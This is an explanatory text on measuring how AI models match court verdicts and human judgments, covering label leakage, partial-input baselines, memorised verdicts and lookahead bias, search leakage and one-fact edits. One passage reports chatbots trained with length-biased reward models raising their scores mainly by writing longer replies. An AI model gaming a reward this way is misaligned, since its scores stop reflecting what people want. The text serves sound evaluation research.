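A model may fail to use a strong hint. *ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an Arabic benchmark built from 13,344 cases in Saudi commercial courts. Twelve models wrote verdicts for 1,329 of the cases, once from the facts alone and once from the facts plus the court's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the twelve, graded each verdict as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

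| Model | Correct, facts only | Correct, with reasoning | Incorrect, facts only | Incorrect, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32.9% | 70.6% | 33.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 65.7% | 29.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.3% | 46.9% | 40.3% | 13.9% |
| Falcon3 7B | 8.7% | 28.7% | 70.9% | 31.1% |

Aya Expanse 32B had the highest share of correct verdicts when given the reasoning, and seven of the twelve models stayed below 60%. These figures make the models look worse than they were, because a correct verdict often had to include the right sum of money, and the researchers say that partially correct answers differed from the court's mostly in style and expression. With the reasoning, ten of the models gave an incorrect verdict in no more than 5.3% of cases. Falcon3 7B is the clearest example of a model failing to use the reasoning, since it was still wrong in almost a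 third of cases. All of these models are old, and current ones would probably make better use of it.

Leakage also affects the scores from facts alone. In one case that Abu Shairah and colleagues print, a contractor sued for 134,835 riyals, and the listed "facts" include the two sides' agreement at the second hearing to settle for that full sum in three instalments. When the facts already contain the result, adding the court's reasoning can't improve the score much, so the benchmark may understate how much the reasoning helps.

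The researchers also removed the court's reasoning one step at a time, starting from the end. Every model made more errors as more steps disappeared. A version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that they had trained on similar cases did better than GPT-4o once three or more steps were missing. The same partial hint therefore helped one model more than another, so a hint that doesn't help one model may still inflate another's score.

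An evaluator can test whether a model responds to wording that implies the verdict by adding such wording to cases that the claimant won. The evaluator inserts a sentence such as "the claimant failed to establish her account" and asks the model again. If many of its answers change to "loss", the model is sensitive to such wording, and similar phrases in the original data have probably affected its score. If few change, a small drop in its score after removing the suspect phrases is weak evidence that the dataset is free of hints, and the evaluator should repeat the test with a stronger model before calling the inputs clean.

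## Testing moral, preference and AI-judge datasets with part of the input removed

Moral dilemmas and pairs of chatbot replies contain no judge-written facts, but their text can still reveal the human verdict. An evaluator can test for this by hiding the part of each item that a person would need to answer. If a model still matches the verdicts much more often than a fixed guess would, something in the remaining text predicts them. The model's score on that text is called a *partial-input baseline*.

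### Sentences that gave away their own labels

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a bench", the hypothesis "Nobody is playing music" is false, but a reader who sees only the hypothesis can't know that.

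In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It gave the correct label for about 67% of the items in SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53% in the later MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would have been correct about a third of the time. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets. On several of them, the classifiers did better than always giving the most common label.

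The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They read a premise and wrote one true, one false and one open hypothesis for it, so they knew each hypothesis's label before writing it, just as a judge knows the result before setting out the facts. Many of them made a hypothesis false by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never", so a classifier could learn that negation usually means "false".

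A high partial-input baseline makes a full-input score less impressive. A model that scores 80% on SNLI is 47 points better than guessing, but only 13 points better than a classifier that wasn't given the premise.

The same test works on data about human values and choices.

| Data | What to hide | What the model still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | The fact that decides the case | The rest of the scenario |
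| Preferences between replies | The user's question | Both replies |
| Predictions of people's choices | The instructions, then what each person saw | The person's earlier choices |
| AI judges with human guidance | The response to be judged | The guidance |

Training a new model on the partial inputs can give different results from testing an already trained model on them, as with the phrases removed from the employment claims. The already trained model may do badly only because the shortened text differs from the text it was trained on.

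### A moral scenario without its decisive fact

Another invented case reads, "I opened my flatmate's post while she was in hospital. She had asked me to look out for a letter from the court." Most people would call this acceptable, but without the second sentence they would probably call it wrong.

A model given only the first sentence of a story can still make a sensible guess. If people judge the act wrong in 80% of a dataset's stories about opening other people's post, always answering "wrong" will match 80% of those verdicts. That guess would reflect ordinary moral knowledge rather than a flaw in the data, but the dataset would be a poor test of whether a model detects an excuse given later in the story.

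The evaluator can avoid this problem by writing a second version of each story in which only the decisive fact changes and the verdict reverses. In the second version, the flatmate had asked the narrator to leave her post alone. With that fact hidden, the two versions are identical, so a model that gives both the same answer gets exactly one right. The most useful figure is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that ignores the decisive fact scores 0%, and tossing a coin for each answer scores 25%.

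Real datasets may contain cruder cues. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights, and experts labelled the 4,496 responses. One question was whether the police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots said yes, and the experts labelled all three responses "misaligned". They also gave that label to two chatbots' responses for supporting the detention of someone who had made death threats but committed no violence, and to one for accepting a condemned prisoner's consent to medical experiments.

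In each of these examples, the misaligned response agreed with a proposal to limit or override a right. Half of the questions asked for a yes or no and a short explanation. If most of those also proposed something the experts considered a violation, the first word of the response would often reveal the label. The two authors who wrote the questions also labelled the responses, so they knew which answer each question was meant to provoke.

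Three examples can't show how common the pattern is, but an evaluator can easily check by hiding the question and everything after the first word of the response, then labeling each "yes" as misaligned. Raad and colleagues report that an AI judge detected misalignment with a weighted F1 of 89.8% (an average of the labels' F1 scores that counts common labels more). That score would be much less impressive if the one-word rule came close to it.

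### Preferred replies without the question

Preference datasets record which of two replies a person liked better. Developers often use them to train a *reward model*, which scores replies to help train a chatbot. A reply's length can be a shortcut for predicting which reply people preferred, but it isn't leakage, because it existed before anyone voted.

Researchers have known about the length cue for years. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen replies were generally longer than rejected ones. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores rose strongly with length. On two of its datasets, training a chatbot with these scores raised the scores mainly by making the replies longer.

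How well length predicts preferences depends on the dataset. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested several simple rules, including choosing the longer reply, on human preference pairs. The rules picked the preferred reply only 51.8% to 52.9% of the time.

Length can also confound a test in which researchers decide beforehand which reply is better. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. If the better documents in such a test are usually longer, an AI judge can match the intended quality by comparing word counts, and the evaluator can't tell whether people preferred those documents for their quality or their length. To separate these explanations, the evaluator needs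 pairs in which the better document is shorter.

Features other than length can also predict votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Their statistical model used the identity of the two chatbots and the formatting, length and wording of the replies. Without using the question, it predicted the winner 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They measured this on the same votes they had used to fit the model, but with so many votes and only about 130 fitted values, that can hardly have raised the figure much.

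The 64.2% reflects which chatbots were compared as well as how their answers were presented, because some chatbots are better than others and usually win. Adding length and wording to the chatbots' identity and formatting raised accuracy only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Each feature also had a small association with the votes. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into about 53%. The same increase in vocabulary variety went with 17% higher odds, or about 54%.

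These features may reflect quality as well as bias, since a longer reply may be more complete. When Zilinskas and colleagues subtracted the features' effect, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking measured ability any better. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) makes a similar point about two models fine-tuned for alignment. Their answers were longer than the original model's on 79% and 89% of prompts, and longer answers won more often, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.25, but thoroughness may have been part of what the training was supposed to produce.

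People also differ in how much they value long replies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 people. Length was one of several features linked with the ratings, but this link was weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback. A rule that always picks the longer reply can therefore do well on average while failing people who want short ones.

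An evaluator can keep length in the test and still measure how much it matters by separately scoring the pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply. Suppose people preferred the longer reply in 650 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 350. A model could agree with them on 70% of all pairs while being right on 585 of the 650 but only 115 of the 350, or 33%, which is worse than guessing at random.

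### Whether reward models use the question

Finding a cue in the data doesn't show that a particular reward model relies on it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why a reward model might learn to ignore questions. The model is trained to widen the gap between the scores it gives the chosen and rejected replies. Each pair of replies usually appears with only one question, so the model can widen the gap by learning what good replies look like in general.

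In one test of the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B, the questions in two of its training datasets were replaced with other questions from the same dataset. The gaps between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected replies stayed centred on their original values.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, ran a similar test on several reward models and found that they usually scored a reply higher with its own question than with a substitute. Both results can be true. Suppose two replies score 8 and 5 with the right question, and 3 and 0 with the wrong one. Both scores fall because neither reply fits the new question, but the gap is still 3 and the model still ranks the first reply higher. An agreement score based on pairs depends only on the gap, so it stays the same.

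Even an unchanged gap isn't necessarily a mistake. If a user asks about tax and both replies are about gardening, a person might also prefer the better-written one. A new question that ought to reverse the preference is more informative. For example, an evaluator can pair the same short and long explanations of a subject first with a request for a single sentence and then with a request for a detailed account. If a reward model scores the long explanation higher both times, its scores don't account for the requested length, which people care about.

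### People's choices without the instructions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict what a person will do next. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people who weren't in its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised models of human cognition did.

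In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much of Centaur's performance depended on understanding the experiments, using the four tasks on which it did best. In one, participants see a series of trees and press one key to plant each tree in a particular garden or another to reject it. Centaur normally reads the instructions and a record of the earlier rounds (each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed), then predicts the next key.

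| What Centaur read | Result against the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The record without instructions | Better on all four tasks |
| The record with a false instruction always to answer J | Better on all four tasks |
| Only the keys the participant had pressed | Better on two of the four tasks |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But they also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original input in every comparison, so it made some use of the parts they removed.

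The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. A record that includes "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree" reveals much of the task, so a careful human reader could also make predictions without the instructions. In the false-instruction test, Centaur had to predict what the participant did. If the record shows someone pressing different keys, that person evidently wasn't following a rule to press J every time, so ignoring the rule gives the best prediction.

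The result in the last row is harder to explain away. A model given no trees, points or instructions can use only the participant's habits, yet on two tasks it beat models designed for the experiment. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach, though he thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof.

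Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur. Across 27 experiments, they measured the fraction of each model's advantage over random guessing that remained when they removed part of the input. A value of 1 means the model kept its full advantage, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

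| Input | Share of the advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The record with generic words in place of its content, such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions again had little effect, but removing what participants saw and what happened afterwards had a large one. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone don't explain their models' success.

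These results suggest that the models normally use the content of the experiments, but they don't show how well a model could do without it. A model with no useful information can score 0 by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below 0, so they were making confident predictions that were often wrong, probably in part because they had never trained on text with the content missing. Measuring how much the earlier choices reveal would require training a new model on those choices alone, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses.

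A model can also predict a person's next choice without being able to make choices as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used Centaur as a simulated participant and found that it struggled to reproduce typical human behaviour, even in tasks it had trained on. For example, it struggled to reproduce the delay before people change their choice when the better option switches. On a card-sorting test that was new to it, Centaur kept to an outdated rule much more often than people do. A record of someone's real choices can keep a model's predictions close to that person's behaviour, but a model acting for a new user has no such record.

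### AI judges that see human annotations

Many evaluations use an AI judge, a language model that grades responses in place of people. Researchers check the judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, and some improve it by showing it examples of human judgments. If those examples include people's opinions of the response it is grading, the judge can copy those opinions.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare chance to measure the difference. It covers AI agents that write messages or take other actions after reading a user's emails, calendar and similar material. For each of 1,350 situations, people compared two possible actions. They marked whether each one disclosed sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, said which they preferred, and explained their answers in writing.

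The researchers carefully labelled 60 of the responses themselves and treated these labels as the correct verdicts. Four AI judges then labelled the same responses with different amounts of help. The table gives the judges' average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| What the judge saw besides the case | Disclosure | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
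| Annotations of both responses, including the one it was judging | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge: the annotators' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The annotations in the third row concern the response being judged, so that row contains a leaked label. Nobody would have those annotations for a new response. Tamber and colleagues recognise this and treat the second row as more representative of real use. In that row, the judge grades a new response using annotations of two older responses to the same request, which are legitimate guidance. For example, a person's explanation that a colleague shouldn't learn about a medical appointment can help the judge grade any response to that request, without revealing whether the new response mentions the appointment.

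The difference between the rows is uncertain because the sample is small. If the two labels are about equally common, changing one answer in 60 moves kappa by about 0.03, so the gain from the leaked labels on disclosure amounts to one or two responses per judge. The leak didn't help every judge. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 on disclosure both without annotations and with annotations of both responses, and 0.67 with annotations of only the other response. The annotators' majority was often wrong by the researchers' standard, so a judge that was already good could score lower by following it.

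The second row may contain a subtler clue, because the researchers kept a pair only if three AI models agreed that at least one of its two responses disclosed sensitive information. So if people found nothing wrong with one response, the other probably disclosed something sensitive. A judge trained on such pairs could learn this pattern. An evaluator can measure it by always giving a response the opposite of its partner's label.

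Tamber and colleagues also had the four judges grade new responses from 12 model runs, with and without annotations of the older responses. The average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when they saw the annotations. No label leaked here, but the result shows only that the judges agreed more with each other, which could happen even if the annotations they all read were mistaken.

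The omission labels have a different weakness. The annotators saw the two responses but not the emails, calendar entries and stored memories behind them, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response included the missing detail. Agreement among the annotators on omissions was very low, with a kappa of 0.12. The AI judges had the full case, so when a judge disagreed with the annotators, it may have detected something they couldn't see.

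An evaluator can test any guidance by hiding the response and asking the judge to label it from the guidance alone. If the judge still matches the verdicts well, the guidance probably contains them. The last row of the table is a simple version of this test, because the annotators' majority label depends only on the annotations. On disclosure, that label did better than the average judge in every condition. Worked examples in a prompt, like those Raad and colleagues gave some of their judges, can also leak verdicts, so no response should be both an example and a test item.

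### What low and high scores leave open

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input baseline scores poorly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets in which a trivial pattern gave away every answer, but only to a model that saw both parts of the input. They then looked for such patterns in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model given simple clues from the premise solved 15% of the items that other researchers had considered hard because hypothesis-only models failed on them.

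Preference data could have the same problem. Suppose people tend to choose whichever reply repeats more words from the question. A model given only the replies can't use this pattern, but a short program that counts shared words can, without understanding either text. An evaluator should therefore also try a few simple rules on the complete input.

A model may still use the removed part of the input even when the baseline is high. In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) wrote 600 test items with edited premises. They found that a model trained on data full of clues in the hypotheses could still change its answer when the premise changed.

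*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, for a reward model that picks the best of 16 solutions to a problem. Its choices were correct 66.5% of the time on average with the problem included and 66.1% with it removed, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Selection therefore kept about four-fifths of its small benefit when the problem was removed. But changing the numbers in the problem altered the model's scores more than deleting the problem did, so the model used the problem when it was included. A solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to check the working without it.

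After finding a high baseline, the evaluator should restore the missing part and change it so that the correct verdict changes. For preference data, this means rewriting the question and asking people to choose again between the same two replies. If the model follows people's new choices, it is using the question, even though it could have scored well on the original dataset without it.

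## Ruling out verdicts remembered from training

Even when the input doesn't reveal the verdict, a model may match it by reproducing it from its training data. Names and dates can identify a published case, as can distinctive facts such as the faulty forklifts and the disputed timesheet in Adair's complaint.

### Remembering the case and knowing what came later

A model can also have hindsight about a case it has never encountered. Suppose that a year after Adair's hearing, a higher court criticises tribunals for expecting employees to keep notes of their conversations. A model trained on that ruling may have learned how tribunals were deciding such claims at the time, which would help it predict that Adair lost. Or it may apply the new rule and side with Adair, against the tribunal. Hindsight about the law can raise or lower an agreement score, while a correct memory of the verdict can only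 raise it.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave early evidence that language models asked to make predictions can draw on outcomes from their training data. They gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to list each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked a model to predict the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, which researchers commonly treat as unpredictable, so the results were probably in its training data. Telling a model not to use future information did not solve the problem.

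A vague memory of a verdict can improve a model's score almost as much as a clear one. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work this out for the Brier score, assuming that a memory moves the model's forecast part of the way towards the true result. Suppose a model with no memory of the case would give Adair a 50% chance of losing. She lost, so its squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.0625. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the error. The gain is largest when the result was surprising and the training data covered it well, so famous upsets make poor test items.

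### Comparing cases from before and after the cutoff

Developers usually state a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have memorised a verdict from after that date, so evaluators often compare its scores on older and newer cases.

Ovcharov compared the accuracy of nine models on 4,908 Multi-Legal-Bench decisions dated up to 2023 with their accuracy on 1,099 from 2025 onward. Ovcharov made the comparison within each task, country and label, so a change in the mix of labels could not affect it. All nine models were less accurate on the newer decisions.

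| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −3.0 | −4.9 to −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.7 | −4.5 to −0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.4 | −4.3 to −0.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −2.4 | −4.1 to −0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.1 | −4.2 to −0.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | −1.9 | −3.7 to 0.0 |
| Nova Pro | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.4 | −3.2 to +0.4 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | −0.3 | −2.1 to +1.7 |

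If memory caused the drop, models that could have seen only the older decisions should have lost more than models that could have seen both groups. Only Llama 3.3 (December 2023) and Llama 4 Maverick (August 2024) have published training cutoffs early enough to rule out their having seen any decision from 2025. They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, well within the range of the other seven models, which lost 1.9 on average. Sonnet 5, one of the most recent models, lost the most. Ovcharov thinks a change in the decisions themselves is a more plausible explanation.

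Ovcharov says that this result limits how much memorisation there could be but doesn't rule it out, because a model could have memorised older decisions and still do worse on newer ones for other reasons. The intervals are also about four points wide, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of a point or two. Some of the other seven models may also not have seen many of the 2025 decisions in training, which would make the two groups more alike. And since most of the tasks ask for the type of court or document, which a model can often find in the text, the result gives little evidence on whether models remember who won contested cases.

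Zhang and Stadie found a more general problem with cutoff comparisons. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using only questions whose answers emerged at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half. Zhang and Stadie attribute this pattern, which evaluators usually take as a sign of memorisation, to recency, since a model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later ones. Equal scores before and after a cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leaked answers either, because the newer cases may be easier. They prove that collecting more scores of the same kind can't settle whether a model memorised answers, and that the evaluator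 needs some outside reference.

One such reference is a similar model whose training ended before any of the test cases. Suppose the model under test agrees with courts on 74% of cases from the year before its cutoff and 66% of cases from the year after. The comparison model, which can't have memorised either group, goes from 68% to 63%. Since memory can't explain that five-point fall, it accounts for an estimated three of the first model's eight points, and the adjusted score for the earlier year is 71%. The comparison model can be less accurate overall, but the age of the cases must affect both models in the same way. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate for memory will be too high.

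*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of models built to have no hindsight, each trained only on text available up to a given month from 2013 to 2024. Their use is limited because they have at most 4 billion parameters, so they would probably be too weak a comparison for a leading model.

An evaluator with many cases close to the cutoff can instead look for a sudden drop in agreement at that date, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised verdicts stop at the cutoff. But people keep writing about a ruling for months, so a model may have read little about the last rulings before its cutoff. A small drop therefore doesn't rule out extensive memorisation of older cases. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff among leading models. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs of five models that had looked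 suspicious on the simple comparison.

Ruling out remembered verdicts depends on knowing when the training data ended, and the stated date is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked the model when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't later change the model or add recent facts to its system prompt.

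### Hiding the names, or giving only the names

Removing names and dates may not stop a model from recognising a case. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages of investor calls, and a language model still identified the company 70% of the time. When they removed dates, the years it inferred correlated with the true years at 0.79. The facts of a lawsuit are probably just as distinctive. Removing more of those facts makes the case harder to recognise but also leaves the model less evidence to judge.

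An evaluator can ask the model to name the parties in each masked case, then give a separate score for the cases it recognises. The other cases may still be contaminated, since the model could remember the verdict without being able to name the case.

New cases avoid the problem. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) used them for SARA, a set of tax-law problems that models might have memorised. The researchers first asked models which of several options matched the original dataset. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so they put the correct option in positions that each model usually avoided. They then built a synthetic test set as legally and structurally complex as the original. For disputes like Adair's, new cases cost more because no court has ruled on them, so the evaluator has to pay people to decide them.

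Another test is to give the model the name of a case and ask for the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) used this method for share prices. The model was given only a company and a date, and had to say whether the share price had gone up or down, or that it didn't know. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of Kodak on 29 July 2020, for which the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The researchers add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure how likely the model is to give an answer. The total was well above zero for dates within the training period and almost zero for later ones. Because the model's answer can be wrong, they also check it against what happened.

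For court cases, the evaluator can give the model the name, court and year, ask who won, and compare the score with the majority baseline. The evaluator should repeat this with cases decided after the model's release, because a model can sometimes guess the outcome from the name. "Adair v Northern Freight Ltd", for example, suggests that an employee sued a company, and the model may have learned how often such claims fail. If the model beats the baseline on old cases but not on new ones, it has probably memorized some verdicts.

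A low score is weaker evidence. A model may not recall a verdict from the name alone, but may recall it when the prompt mentions the forklifts and the timesheet. A cautious model may also say that it doesn't know even when it remembers the verdict. GPT-4o's answers about the Biden–Xi meeting show how much the wording of a prompt can matter.

### Predicting cases that nobody has decided

Recording predictions for pending cases rules out memory completely and also removes a clue that tests on finished cases contain. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question already has an answer can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, a model asked whether Adair won or lost can deduce that she didn't settle.

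Several organisations have published predictions before a ruling. *The Economist* forecasts US Supreme Court decisions with a tool called SCOTUSbot. While the birthright citizenship case was still pending, SCOTUSbot forecast that President Trump would lose, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) let members of the public compete with the models on several cases. An article in the National Law Review reported the predictions of three legal AI tools in *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute about a police warrant for location data. All three predicted that the court would reverse the ruling below, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Nobody can adjust a published forecast afterwards, but a handful of prominent cases is too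 small a sample to estimate an agreement score.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on its merits in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The court heard 59 cases that term (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). All four models came out before the term's first argument, so the rulings can't have been in their original training data. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the researchers conclude that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

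A model that knows how each justice usually votes can match many votes without assessing the case, so an evaluator should compare the model with a rule that predicts votes from ideology alone. Legalytics used ideology scores and simple fixed rules as baselines when it examined whether the questions at oral argument predicted the 495 votes in 56 signed decisions from the same term.

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) provides a human baseline for the previous term. Stiglitz trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, and held back the term that began in October 2024 for testing.

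| Forecaster | Cases correct | Individual votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Human crowd | 76% | 80% |

The model's six-point lead comes to about four cases if the term had about 60, and the crowd did better on individual votes. Stiglitz also ran his test after the rulings, so the comparison is fair only if the training data of the pretrained model he started from contained nothing about them.

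Even when a model's forecast is recorded, it may rely on other people's judgment. Lawyers and forecasting sites publish predictions before major rulings, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may copy these from its training data or search results. Agreement with the court would then partly measure how well the commentators had predicted the ruling. Obscure cases make a better test because few people have written about them.

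### When the model can search the web

Live web search can undo all of these precautions, because a model may find the judgment or an article about it. Limiting the search to pages dated before the ruling does not reliably prevent this. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result dated 14 January mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update pages without changing the date, and an old article may have new headlines beside it.

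Correctly dated pages can also reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for Adair's employer might likewise rank an old page about its forklifts first because many people had looked for that page after the judgment.

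For decided cases, the evaluator should replace live search with a fixed collection of documents saved before the ruling, and search it with a simple word-matching program. The program will probably find less useful material than a modern search engine. For pending cases, the model can search the live web, as long as the evaluator saves, before the court rules, both the model's answer and the pages it read.

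## Checking whether matching verdicts rest on matching reasons

Suppose a tribunal decides claims like Adair's mainly on whether the employee has a written record of what she reported, and claimants with a record usually have a lawyer too. A model that sides with every claimant who has a lawyer might match the tribunal in 90 of 100 past cases, even if the inputs contain no leaks and the model has memorized none of the verdicts. If a charity later provides a lawyer for every claimant, the model will side with all of them, and if only half of these new claimants have a record, its agreement with the tribunal will fall to about 50%.

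A model can learn a shortcut that past cases don't expose, so to judge how it will decide different cases, an evaluator has to find out what its decisions depend on. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference such as crowd workers' labels, and in 33 they asked the model to justify its verdicts. None tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

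### Changing one fact at a time

The most direct method is to change the facts of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 paper in *Nature*, explains the idea in UAB Reporter (2026). He distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant facts.

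In Adair's complaint, an evaluator could change the date of her report about the brakes from 3 March to 20 March. The manager dismissed her on 14 March, so her report could no longer have been his reason, and a model that sided with her on that ground should change its answer. The answer should stay the same if the evaluator instead moves both the report and the dismissal a week later, or adds a sentence saying that Adair has a lawyer.

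As with any invented case, people have to supply the verdicts.

1. Several people decide each version of a case, and nobody sees more than one version.
2. The evaluator sorts the edits into those that reversed the majority's verdict and those that left it alone.
3. The model decides the unedited case several times, to show how often its answer changes for no reason.
4. The model decides the edited versions, and the evaluator reports how often it changed its verdict after each kind of edit.

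Combining the scores for relevant and irrelevant edits would hide too much. A model that never changes its answer scores perfectly on the irrelevant edits, and a model that answers at random will follow about half of the relevant ones.

### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested edits that changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios but left the text nearly the same. Each edit changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". The scenarios came from a set of 464 on which Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and those of GPT-3.5.

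They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. The instructions warned everyone that odd wording was not a mistake.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
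| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 on average and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. The average human rating switched between ethical and unethical in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

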